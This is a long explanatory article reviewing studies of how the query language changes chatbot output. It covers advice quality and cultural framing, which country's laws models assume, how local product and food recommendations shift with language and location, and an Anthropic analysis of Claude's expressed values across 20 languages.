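All five models gave their best answers in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in Chinese and Portuguese. Sarvam-m and Magistral are both versions of the same Mistral model, but Sarvam-m, which its developers adapted for India, was better in Hindi, while Magistral was better in Chinese and Portuguese. Further training can evidently narrow the gap for a particular language.

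The judge might have been biased toward English text. To test this, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, even though the judge read them in Hindi, so a bias against Hindi text can't fully explain the lower scores for Hindi answers. Jain and Chopra did not repeat the test for Swahili or Hebrew, which a judge may read less well.

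To look for cultural differences, they then translated all the answers into English and had a model assign each one to English or Western, Chinese, Indian, Latin American, African or Jewish culture. The model assigned most answers to the culture associated with the original language, although the requests were meant to be culturally neutral.

That result probably overstates the effect. The judge had to choose one of the six cultures and could not call an answer neutral. If an exercise plan contained no cultural references, a slight trace of Hindi phrasing in the translation could have determined the judge's choice. The judge also received the user's request, and Jain and Chopra describe translating only the answers. If the requests stayed in their original languages, the judge could have recognised the culture from the language.

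At least one request already contained a cue to the user's background, whatever language it was written in. It asks for advice on buying a house that costs "75lacks". "Lacks" here means lakhs, a South Asian unit of 100,000, which suggests an Indian buyer.

A separate test avoided some of these problems. Jain and Chopra gave Qwen3-14B more than 750 factual questions about customs in 29 regions, in all six languages. Its accuracy on each country's customs varied significantly with the language. When they instead added random strings of characters to the questions, accuracy fell somewhat but did not depend significantly on which string they used. Accuracy thus varied more between languages than between random strings.

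### Lower quality and a different cultural frame

An answer in Hindi can differ from the English one because it is worse or because it suits a different kind of person, and the two are easy to confuse. One of Jain and Chopra's requests is for a week of meatless meals with 120 grams of protein and 3,000 calories a day, with the counts for each meal. If the Hindi answer leaves out the calorie counts, it is worse for everyone. If it has all the counts but suggests dal and paneer where the English answer suggests tofu and black beans, only the cultural frame has changed. A user in Lucknow may prefer the Hindi version, while a Hindi speaker in Toronto might be happy with either.

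It therefore helps to ask whether the better answer depends on the user. A wrong protein count is an error for any user, but one Hindi speaker may welcome advice to consult their parents before changing jobs and another may be irritated by it. A judge cannot mark that advice right or wrong without knowing more about the user.

Jain and Chopra conclude that the change in cultural context affects the quality of the answers. Their data show that cultural context and quality both vary with the language, but not that one causes the other. A model trained on little Swahili may write poor advice in Swahili for that reason alone. Comparing answers within one language would be more informative, for example by checking whether the Hindi answers that the judge classified as Indian scored lower than those it classified as Western.

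The two problems sometimes coincide. A model that gets facts about Brazilian customs wrong when asked in Hebrew makes an error about culture and also gives a worse answer to any reader who wanted those facts.

The distinction also affects what a developer should do. Judging by the translation test, writing answers in English and translating them into Hindi would probably make them more complete and accurate. But the meal plan would still be designed for English speakers, and the higher quality score would hide this. More and better Hindi training data might improve quality without this problem, though it would not help the chatbot recognise that a Hindi speaker lives in Toronto.

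The audit of the three larger models measured only how individualist their advice was. A Hindi answer could have scored as more collectivist because it recommended a compromise with the family or because it was vaguer and took no side, and the score would be the same in either case.

### A family dispute in Indonesian

The opposite problem can also occur, where a model answers in the user's language without adapting its advice to the user's culture. Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound, described a case from Indonesia in The Jakarta Post. A friend of his had asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. ChatGPT replied in flawless Indonesian but advised him to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin thinks this advice reflects American assumptions that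 fit poorly with the emphasis on consensus and harmony in Indonesian family life.

If the account is accurate, it shows that fluent Indonesian does not guarantee advice based on Indonesian norms, but not how often this happens. Barkin heard about the conversation from his friend, and probably would not have written about an unremarkable one. His article does not reproduce the question or identify the version of ChatGPT, so nobody can repeat the question in English to see whether the advice changes. The friend may also have described relatives whose behaviour would lead many Indonesians to recommend keeping some distance from them.

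Barkin also ran his own tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The most revealing test involved *malu*, an Indonesian word that dictionaries translate as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but when he used the word in describing a situation, all three treated it as a private emotion. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

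The models thus contained the relevant knowledge and did not use it in their advice. But Barkin interpreted the answers himself, and he did not report in his newspaper article how many he collected or how many fitted the pattern.

His observations seem to conflict with those of Jain and Chopra, whose judge found Indian traits in most Hindi answers. Both could be right if language changes the examples in an answer more readily than its norms. For example, a chatbot could suggest that a user settle a quarrel with his brother during the family visits at the end of Ramadan. That would be enough for a judge to call the answer Indonesian, even if the chatbot also advised him to stop seeing his brother should the visit go badly.

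## Questions about law and public services: which country's rules the model assumes

Wang and Suresh audited how models answer questions about law and public services, which leave less room for opinion than the question of how Barkin's friend should have handled his family. Their prompts named no country, so each model had to use the rules of whichever country it assumes by default.

### Sixty topics without a country

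The 60 prompts are short noun phrases, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". Others concern taxes, pensions, health care, schools, courts and data protection. Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote matching English and Chinese versions.

Four of the models came from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt three times: with no system prompt, with one that asked for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and with one that demanded a single best response. This makes

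60 prompts × 2 languages × 7 models × 3 conditions = 2,520 answers.

None of the three conditions gave the model a location. A provider could supply one without restricting the language. For example, a research prompt in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) tells the model to assume Swiss law applies but to answer in the language of the query.

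A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written an answer, recorded whose rules it mainly described. Three possible answers about income tax illustrate the coding:

| What the answer contains | Category |
|---|---|
| US federal tax brackets and the Internal Revenue Service | US |
| US and Chinese tax brackets | Multiple |
| A statement that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates, with no country named | Generic |

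The remaining categories were China, any other single jurisdiction, and refusals or off-topic replies. An answer counted as American or Chinese if it referred to a national agency of that country, even if it named no country. A second coder independently labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125 of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### The countries the models assumed

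The table gives the percentage of answers in each category, without a system prompt and with the demand for one answer.

| Condition | Developers | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| No system prompt | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| No system prompt | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
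| No system prompt | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer demanded | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer demanded | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer demanded | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer demanded | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

Without a system prompt, the American models assumed US rules in 29.2 percent of their English answers and Chinese rules in 42.9 percent of their Chinese answers. They almost never assumed Chinese rules in English answers or US rules in Chinese answers. Adding a request for a helpful answer barely changed the first two figures, which rose to 30.0 and 44.6 percent.

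The models assumed a single country less often in English, where most answers compared several countries or stayed general. When a Chinese answer assumed a single country, it was nearly always China. Only one of the 420 Chinese answers without a system prompt described the rules of a single country other than China or the United States. A Chinese speaker in Germany or Singapore would therefore almost never have received an answer about only their own country's rules, although about 12 percent of the answers covered several countries.

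### The language gap

Wang and Suresh measure the effect of language as a difference between two proportions. For Chinese rules, the *language gap* is

gap for China = share of Chinese answers that assume Chinese rules − share of English answers that assume Chinese rules

For the American models without a system prompt, this is

42.9% − 0.4% = 42.5 percentage points.

For the United States, the gap is the share of English answers that assume US rules minus the share of Chinese answers that do. It is about 28 points for the same models.

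The measure separates the effect of language from a fixed default. A model that applied American law to everybody would have a gap of zero but give most of the world the wrong rules, so a small gap does not prove that a model handles missing information well.

The 95 percent interval for the gap of 42.5 points runs from 17.1 to 65.0, which is wide partly because the group contains only four models. The direction is much more certain than the size, since both gaps were positive in all seven models under each of the three conditions. If language had no effect and each model were equally likely to have a positive or negative gap for China, the chance of all seven being positive would be 1 in 2⁷ = 128. However, the models were probably trained on much of the same web text, so their results are not fully independent.

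### The demand for a single answer

An answer that compares five countries does not show which one the model would choose if it had to. When the system prompt required a single answer, comparisons fell below 1 percent. Across the seven models, 74.5 percent of English answers then assumed US rules, and 53.3 percent of Chinese answers assumed Chinese rules. The system prompt contained no information about the user, so the models had no more evidence than before about which country's rules applied.

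Nearly all of this change occurred in English. Without a system prompt, the seven models assumed US rules in 23.6 percent of English answers, and the demand for one answer roughly tripled that share. In Chinese, the share of answers that assumed Chinese rules rose only from 51.0 to 53.3 percent. Among the Chinese models, it fell from 61.7 to 46.1 percent, while generic answers rose from 17.8 to 47.2 percent, since a model can comply by giving a single general definition that assumes no country. A company that tells its chatbot to be decisive may therefore create more wrong assumptions in English than in Chinese.

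### The developer's country

The country whose rules the models assumed depended more on the language of the question than on where the model was developed. Averaged over the three conditions, the Chinese models assumed Chinese rules in 51.3 percent of their Chinese answers but only 3.3 percent of their English ones. The American models assumed US rules in 42.9 percent of English answers and 0.7 percent of Chinese answers. When the models had to choose, the Chinese models picked US rules in English more often than the American models did. Developers in both countries train on text in both languages, which may explain why their models share these defaults.

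The developer still seems to matter a little. Without a system prompt, the Chinese models assumed Chinese rules in 7.8 percent of English answers, and the American models did so in 0.4 percent. The Chinese models also compared several countries far more often. Models from the same country differed too. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 assumed US rules in 25.0 percent of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 53.9 percent.

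### What a wrong assumption could cost

Suppose the woman in Germany sends the audit's Chinese prompt about unemployment insurance and gets the rules of mainland China. She may go to the wrong office, miss the German deadline to register as a jobseeker, and never learn that having a child would raise her benefit. If she suspects the answer is wrong, she has to find the German rules herself, possibly in a language she reads less easily. Wang and Suresh, following research on public administration, count this extra checking as part of administrative burden.

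They inferred these harms from the answers. No users took part in the audit, so it did not measure whether people notice when an answer assumes the wrong country, trust the answer or act on it. The coding also puts an answer that begins "Under Chinese law" in the same category as one that gives the same rules without naming China, although she would find it much harder to recognise the second as wrong.

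English speakers outside the United States face a similar risk. Wang and Suresh cite a guide from Yerty that warns that chatbots bring foreign law into British employment disputes and miss tribunal deadlines. The guide does not show how common these errors are.

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used *WildSEEK*, a collection of 3,077 real English queries, to test how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell back on American laws, institutions or norms when a query contained no sign of a country. The models did so in 9.13 percent of answers without web search, and switching search on did not lower the overall rate. Only 247 of the queries concerned law, and many others, such as a request for foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere, so this figure is not an error rate for legal questions. The failures were also counted by a model judge that had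 found only three quarters of them in a sample labelled by people. Because all the queries were in English, the result does not show whether the American default depends on the language of the query.

### Limits of the audit

Real users rarely send a bare noun phrase. They may mention a city, a currency or an employer, and they can correct the chatbot in a later message. So the 60 prompts show what a model assumes when it has almost no information, but not how often real conversations go wrong. Another limitation is that one person labelled nearly all the answers, though as much disagreement as the second coder found could hardly produce gaps of 40 points.

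Wang and Suresh reached four of the models through a company's servers, where hidden instructions or localisation could have affected the answers. But they ran Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models on their own machines, and these three showed the same pattern, so hidden localisation by a provider cannot be the whole explanation.

The wording of the prompts is harder to rule out as a cause of the measured gap. The English versions use the American spelling "labor" and the terms "labor unions" and "antitrust", where a British writer would probably use "trade unions" and "competition law". The Chinese versions use simplified characters and terms from mainland statutes, such as 劳动合同 for an employment contract, which Taiwanese law calls 勞動契約. Some of the gap may come from these cues rather than the language as a whole. Repeating the test with British English and traditional characters would show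 how much.

### Languages that many countries share

The audit covers only English and Chinese, and Wang and Suresh leave Spanish, French, Arabic and Hindi to future work. These languages matter because a model that defaults to one country's rules could be wrong even for users who live where the language is official. French, for instance, is an official language in 27 countries, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

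It isn't obvious which country a model would assume for a question in Spanish. Mexico has the most Spanish speakers, but *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) found that most of the ten models tested knew the vocabulary of Spain best. Those models may also assume Spain's laws, but Kawasaki did not test this.

The broadest relevant test, in *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, most of them from local exams, along with English translations. The paper labels some questions region-conditional, meaning that the correct answer depends on the country, as with speed limits or voting ages. It notes that the language alone doesn't determine the answer when such a question is in Spanish, Arabic, English, French or Portuguese. The table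 compares these questions with region-agnostic ones, such as mathematics, whose answers are the same everywhere.

| Model | Region-agnostic accuracy: original → English | Region-conditional accuracy: original → English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% → 75.5% | 77.7% → 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% → 76.0% | 76.2% → 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% → 76.0% | 75.9% → 67.7% |

Translation into English reduced all three models' accuracy more on the region-conditional questions, possibly because the original language helped them identify the country. A driving-test question in Greek almost certainly concerns Greece, while its English translation could be about any country. If that is the reason, using language as a cue to jurisdiction often helps people who live where their language is spoken. But the reason may instead be that local facts are easier for a model to retrieve in the language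 it learned them in. Gemini's accuracy fell even further, from 75.2 to 63.3 percent, on questions about local customs and other local knowledge, whose answers do not depend on guessing a country.

When a question names the law, the model doesn't have to guess which country's rules apply, and the language of the question seems to matter much less. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models with questions in Arabic and English about two named laws, Saudi Arabia's data protection law and the GDPR, its European Union counterpart. Two models were more accurate in English and one in Arabic, but the differences were within the margin of error. The choice of law mattered far more, with accuracy between 89 and 93 percent on the European law and between 29 and 46 percent on the Saudi one.

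Models' knowledge of Latin American law is also uneven. *Mind the Gap*, a review of 41 papers, found no dedicated set of legal test questions for Spanish-speaking countries. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) have since written 1,042 questions for Colombia in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. They instructed each of 15 models to answer as an expert in Colombian law, so no model had to infer the country. The best model answered 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. A user in Bogotá who names her country would avoid answers based on Spanish or Mexican law but could still receive the wrong Colombian rule.

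A model may also treat a named country as a cultural cue instead of a legal one. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (2026) tested models on financial questions that mentioned a Gulf country, where both Islamic and conventional products may be legal. The models leaned mildly towards Islamic finance even when users described themselves as Christian or secular. Explicitly mentioning the country's regulations made no measurable difference.

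## Product and food recommendations: the effect of language and of location

Unlike questions about unemployment benefit, requests for recommendations seldom have one right answer, but some recommendations are useless, such as accounting software that doesn't handle the taxes in the user's country. Early tests suggested that chatbots gave too little weight to the language of such requests. In newer tests, language greatly affects the recommendations for some products but has no effect for others, and the user's location can outweigh it.

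### Holidays and songs in 2023

*Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT and two other OpenAI models to list ten public holidays, in English and ten other languages. It did the same for songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, history and mountains. Each item earned a point if Wikipedia linked it to the culture of the query language, so Thanksgiving counted only in English, while New Year's Day counted in all 11 languages.

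ChatGPT averaged 7.3 points out of 10 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. Its Chinese-language list of public holidays included Halloween, St Patrick's Day and the Fourth of July. GPT-4 averaged 1.2 in the other languages, down from 3.1 for the older text-davinci-003. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because later models had more safety training, most of it in English.

The low average includes both real errors and harmless choices. A person in China who asks for public holidays and is given Thanksgiving gets wrong information. For songs, ChatGPT scored 0 in all nine non-English languages with published results, but a French speaker who asks for ten songs may be happy with ten English ones. The scoring also favours English because an item from any English-speaking country counts, so a Canadian holiday counts even for a user in Nairobi.

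ChatGPT knew the local items. Its average score in languages other than English rose from 1.4 to 9.9 when the prompt began with "In the culture of" and the name of the language. Telling it to consider the culture associated with the query language, without naming it, did not help (1.1), and ChatGPT replied that it had no specific culture. Training data probably mattered too, since Baidu's ERNIE scored 7.6 in Chinese and GPT-4 scored 1.8.

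Naming the culture of the language would not have helped the woman in Germany. If she asks in Chinese which public holidays are coming up, she probably wants to know when her office will be closed. The Dragon Boat Festival would be as wrong an answer as Thanksgiving, because neither is a public holiday in Germany.

### A person having dinner

None of those lists covered food. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, had seven models write about 50 words on everyday scenes, such as "a person having dinner", in 13 languages. The scenes involved food, drinks, clothing, books, music or transport, and each model wrote 500 texts per prompt. GPT-4o-mini then picked out the dishes, book titles and other items, and a program looked up their origins in Wikidata, a public database. The main measure for comparing countries was

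culture specificity = items associated with a country / all items identified

If 120 of the 200 dishes in a set of Turkish texts came from Turkey, for example, the specificity for Turkey would be 0.6.

The neutral prompts named no country, yet Llama 3's texts had high specificity when language and country matched, as with Turkish and Turkey or Chinese and China. Items from China, Italy and the United States also appeared in texts in other languages. The effect of language was much stronger than Wang and colleagues found. The models were newer, but the topics may explain more of the difference, because a model is more likely to name something local when writing about dinner than when listing songs, many of which are worldwide hits.

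Naming the person's country raised the specificity further in most cases. With Llama 3, a typical first name such as Juan had a weaker effect. For nearly all countries and models, naming the country made the most difference in English. Texts in Turkish already contain many Turkish dishes, so naming Turkey may add less there than in English. This wouldn't explain why naming Thailand also made more difference in English than in Turkish, since Turkish texts presumably contain few Thai dishes to begin with. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models respond more to cultural cues in English because they were trained on so much English text.

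The language continued to affect the choice of items even when two prompts named the same country. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap between languages as

overlap = items named in both languages / items named in either language

The models' average overlap ranged from 0.11 to 0.21. If two languages each produced 30 dishes for India, an overlap of 0.2 would mean that the two lists shared only ten. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since two batches of texts in the same language would not match exactly either.

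High specificity does not guarantee a good suggestion. In one set of 500 English texts about an American reader, 499 mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Between 26 and 36 percent of the items, depending on the topic, had no match in Wikidata, and many of these were books, songs or dishes the model made up. Writing about what someone else eats is also a different task from recommending food to the user.

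### Accounting software in four countries

Neither of these studies told the model where the user was. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (Żatuchin, 2026) varied location and language separately. Żatuchin made 234 test runs on 29 and 30 August 2026, 162 on ChatGPT's website without logging in and 72 through OpenAI's programming interface (API). He used internet connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn, and wrote in English, German, Norwegian, Turkish, Estonian and Russian.

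In his main question, he asked for accounting software for freelancers. He asked it six times in each combination of language and location, each time in a fresh browser session. The table shows how many of the six answers named each leading local product, and how many named any global product, such as FreshBooks or QuickBooks.

| Connection | Query language | Local products | Answers with a global product |
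|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | German | Lexware 6, sevdesk 6, Papierkram 6 | 0 |
| Berlin | English | Lexware 3, sevdesk 3, Accountable 3 | 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | Fiken 6, Tripletex 6, Conta 6 | 0 |
| Oslo | English | Fiken 1 | 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | Paraşüt 6, Logo 6, Mikro 3 | 0 |
| Istanbul | English | None | 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | Merit Aktiva 6, SimplBooks 5, Directo 4 | 1 |
| Tallinn | Russian | Merit Aktiva 4, SimplBooks 4, Xolo 3 | 6 |
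| Tallinn | English | None | 6 |

In Oslo, the language replaced almost the whole list. All six Norwegian answers named Fiken, Tripletex and Conta and no global product. All six English answers named FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave, and only one also named Fiken. Such a large difference is unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs. Seven of the 12 answers named Fiken. If the language had no effect, the probability that all six Norwegian answers would be among those seven is

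(ways to choose 6 from 7) / (ways to choose 6 from 12) = 7 / 924 ≈ 0.008

Ordinary web search results seem to vary much less from person to person. Żatuchin cites a 2013 study in which about 12 percent of Google results differed between otherwise identical users, mostly because of location. An English-speaking designer who has just moved to Oslo has to follow the same Norwegian tax rules as her neighbours, but the chatbot would probably recommend none of the products they use.

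### Turkish in Berlin and Russian in Tallinn

The same test included two cases that resemble those of diaspora users. When Żatuchin asked in Turkish from Berlin, ChatGPT answered in Turkish but recommended mainly German software. Lexware and sevdesk each appeared in five of the six answers and FastBill in four, while the Turkish products Paraşüt, Logo and Mikro appeared in one each. ChatGPT also stated its assumption, opening with words that translate as "if you work as a freelancer in Germany". The same question asked from Istanbul produced Turkish products and no German ones.

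The location thus corrected the guess ChatGPT might have made from the language alone, as the German connection did in the invented example of Turkish queries. A user with a business in Izmir could also tell from the answer's opening that it was not for her.

When asked in Russian from Tallinn about accounting software, ChatGPT named Merit Aktiva and SimplBooks in four of six answers each. It named global products in all six, but no Russian ones. This is weaker evidence than the Turkish case, because there was no matching test from Russia. ChatGPT might have left out Russian software wherever the user was. The runs from Istanbul rule out that explanation for the Turkish results.

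Small details of how mentions are counted can change results like these. One Turkish supplier is called Kolay, which is also the Turkish word for "easy". Żatuchin's program at first counted the supplier in four of the six answers from Berlin, but every match was the ordinary adjective, in phrases such as "very easy to use". He corrected this by making the search case-sensitive.

A network address can also give the wrong location. Żatuchin used VPN connections in the study, so ChatGPT could address someone as a freelancer in Germany when that person was elsewhere.

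Businesses that build their own chatbots may not have the user's location. Żatuchin found that the API gave an answer suited to the United States when he asked in English, because it had no information about his location. Developers can sometimes supply this information. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026), for example, tests OpenAI's web search tool with different cities as the user's approximate location. According to *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant recommendations, Google's interface for connecting Gemini to web search has no such setting, so the location has to be included in the question.

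### English and local suppliers

English limited the effect of location in these tests. In two of the six answers to English queries sent from Tallinn, ChatGPT said that the user was in Estonia and that Estonian VAT and electronic invoicing were reasons to choose a locally focused system. It then named five global products and no Estonian one. When queried in Russian over the same connection, it mentioned Estonia in all six answers and recommended Estonian products in most of them.

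Bayes' rule would suggest nearly the opposite, since the location of the user's connection should count for more when the language is as weak a clue as English. ChatGPT seems to have treated English as a sign that the user wanted international products. Some people in Tallinn who write in English may want those, but a freelancer there still has to file Estonian taxes.

Half of the English answers from Berlin named Lexware, so the location was not always ignored in English. Żatuchin suggests that German and Norwegian suppliers may publish more in English than Turkish and Estonian ones. He did not measure this, and one result counts against it. He had expected some Estonian accounting firms to appear in English answers, because they publish English documentation for foreigners who run companies through Estonia's e-Residency programme, but none did. He also could not tell whether the cause was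 the model or its web search, because the answers on the website did not include sources.

*The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026), an earlier and much larger study, found a similar disadvantage for local companies when questions were in English. It covered 35,640 answers about 66 brands from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity Sonar Pro, in 12 languages. Some questions asked for the leading companies of an industry in a given market. When the question was in the brand's home language instead of English, the share of answers that named the brand rose by 80 percentage points for mainly local brands and by 15 points for international ones. The language had much less effect on how favourably the models described a brand.

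Even though those questions named the market, the models left out most local brands when asked in English. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that naming a country has its strongest effect in English. The results may differ because many English pages discuss Turkish food but few discuss a Lithuanian supermarket chain.

Models also differ in their defaults when the query is in English. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Chinese and international models with English questions only. The Chinese models named Chinese brands in 96.8 percent of cases, compared with 31.2 percent for the international models. The Chinese models mentioned more brands in general, but the gap for Western brands was only nine percentage points. An English-speaking buyer may therefore get different product recommendations depending on who developed the chatbot.

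### Project management software

Żatuchin also asked ChatGPT to recommend project management software for a small marketing agency, and the language of the query had no visible effect. ChatGPT named no domestic product in Germany, Norway, Türkiye or Estonia, whether he asked in English or in the local language (he did not ask in English from Tallinn). Nearly every answer recommended ClickUp and Asana.

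Żatuchin had chosen project management software as a comparison because he thought these countries had no strong suppliers of their own, but Germany has awork, factro, Stackfield and Zenkit, and Estonia has Scoro. A domestic industry is therefore not enough to produce a language effect. He suggests that the effect depends on regulation. Accounting software has to follow national rules on VAT, invoices and tax forms, but an agency in Oslo can manage its projects with the same tool as one in Berlin.

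Two categories are too few to establish this, and he acknowledges that he would need a third that has local suppliers but no national regulation. The German project management tools may just be less well known than Lexware. Regulation also can't be necessary for every language effect, because models put Turkish dishes into a Turkish text about dinner without any law requiring it. At most, regulation may explain which kinds of software a chatbot localises.

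### How much six runs can show

Żatuchin's results are clearest where the answers in two languages hardly overlapped. Smaller differences mean little, because ChatGPT often changed its recommendation between identical runs. Its first choice varied across the six runs in four of six software categories, equally often on the website and through the API. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, likewise found that identical queries often retrieved quite different sources.

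Even a result of six out of six leaves room for doubt. If a product takes first place in 90 percent of answers, the probability that it does so in all six runs is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

so such a product would look completely stable in about half of all six-run tests. In the same way, a product that ChatGPT names in 39 percent of answers has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in none of the six. The missing Estonian products in English may be rare recommendations and not impossible ones.

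The experiment also covered only one provider and one wording of each question. Most of the website runs took place one after another in a single evening, and OpenAI does not disclose which model its website uses for logged-out visitors.

Żatuchin also has a financial interest in the result. He is the chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which measures how often chatbots mention its clients' brands. A strong language effect gives businesses a reason to buy these measurements in several languages. He discloses this and has published the records of all 234 runs, so other people can check his counts. They can't be sure of repeating the test exactly, because ChatGPT may have changed since August 2026.

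### Airlines, hotels and headphones

A language can also change the ranking of products when the user's market is fixed. An October 2026 article in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, reports a test of 1,650 answers to shopping and travel questions. Most came from Claude Sonnet 5 without web search. The author asked about six purchases in English, Arabic, Russian, simplified Chinese and Persian, with 40 runs each, which makes

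6 purchases × 5 languages × 40 runs = 1,200 answers.

The other 450 answers repeated two of the questions with web search switched on, or with ChatGPT and Gemini.

One question was about a return flight from London to Tenerife. The table shows how often Claude made each airline its final recommendation, in percent.

| Airline | English | Arabic | Russian | Chinese | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
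| British Airways | 12.5 | 45.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 52.5 |
| Jet2 | 45.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| easyJet | 35.0 | 17.5 | 72.5 | 50.0 | 12.5 |
| TUI Airways | 2.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Ryanair | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 60-point gap for easyJet between Russian and Persian has a margin of error of about 17 points with 40 runs per language, so random variation between runs does not explain it.

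Hotel recommendations also varied, with Claude choosing Hotel Botánico in 32.5 percent of its English answers and none of its Russian ones. Language had less effect on the other four purchases, for which the same brand came first in all five languages. For example, Sony was always the most recommended headphone brand, though its share was only 50 percent in English and at least 87.5 percent in every other language.

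Everybody who flies from London to Tenerife has the same airlines to choose from, and Claude did not suggest an Iranian airline to Persian speakers, so these differences are not localisation in the usual sense. A Persian speaker in London has no obvious reason to prefer British Airways to easyJet, and Claude cannot infer her budget or luggage from the language of her question. Claude would do better to ask about those, or to compare the airlines on price and baggage.

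The test is weaker evidence than the academic studies because it used one wording per purchase and relied on a program to identify the final recommendation from typical phrases in each language, such as "my recommendation". The author checked about 40 answers by hand. In about 5 percent of the Chinese answers, an airline's name appeared only in Chinese characters, and the author had to add those forms to the program. Counting errors of that size could shift a figure by a few points, but they could not produce the gap between Russian and Persian.

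## Real conversations: Claude's expressed values in 20 languages

In most of the experiments on advice, public services and recommendations, researchers wrote the questions. Anthropic, which develops Claude, can also study what users ask. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* compared Claude's replies in 309,815 real conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, in the 20 languages most common there.

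The study defines a value broadly. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts any normative consideration that a reply states or demonstrates, including accuracy and encouragement as well as honesty. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that Anthropic describes patterns in the replies and does not claim that Claude holds these values as an agent.

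### From conversations to four axes

Huang and colleagues had found 3,307 values in conversations with older Claude models. For the new study, Anthropic's researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. They then sampled conversations from two weeks in May 2026 in which the user had set Claude a subjective task, one with no universally right answer. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages, which makes

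309,815 / (3 × 20) ≈ 5,164 conversations per model and language.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers used the same process to identify the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

Comparing 339 values one by one would be unwieldy, so they looked for values that tend to occur together. Replies with the label "warm" often also have the labels "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" and "accurate". A single axis from warmth to rigour can therefore summarise all five. Methods of this kind typically give each value a weight and calculate a conversation's position on the axis as

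position = sum over values of weight × (label − average label)

where the label is 1 if the value is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose that encouragement has a weight of +1 and accuracy a weight of −1, and that each is present in half of all conversations. A reply that only encourages then scores +1, and one that only corrects mistakes scores −1. A reply that does both scores 0, as does a reply that does neither.

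The researchers also controlled for task, topic and the user's values. To see why this is necessary, suppose that warmth appears in 80 percent of replies about relationships and 30 percent of replies about business reports, whatever the language. If 60 percent of the Hindi conversations and 20 percent of the English ones concern relationships, and the rest concern reports, warmth will appear in

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of the Hindi replies

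and

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of the English replies.

The language has no effect in this example, and the 20-point difference comes entirely from what people asked.

### Warmth, caution, candour and execution

The table shows the four axes, some of the values that contribute to each end, and the languages that Anthropic's text singles out.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages at each end |
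|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, transparency | Results orientation, optimisation | Dutch / Indonesian |

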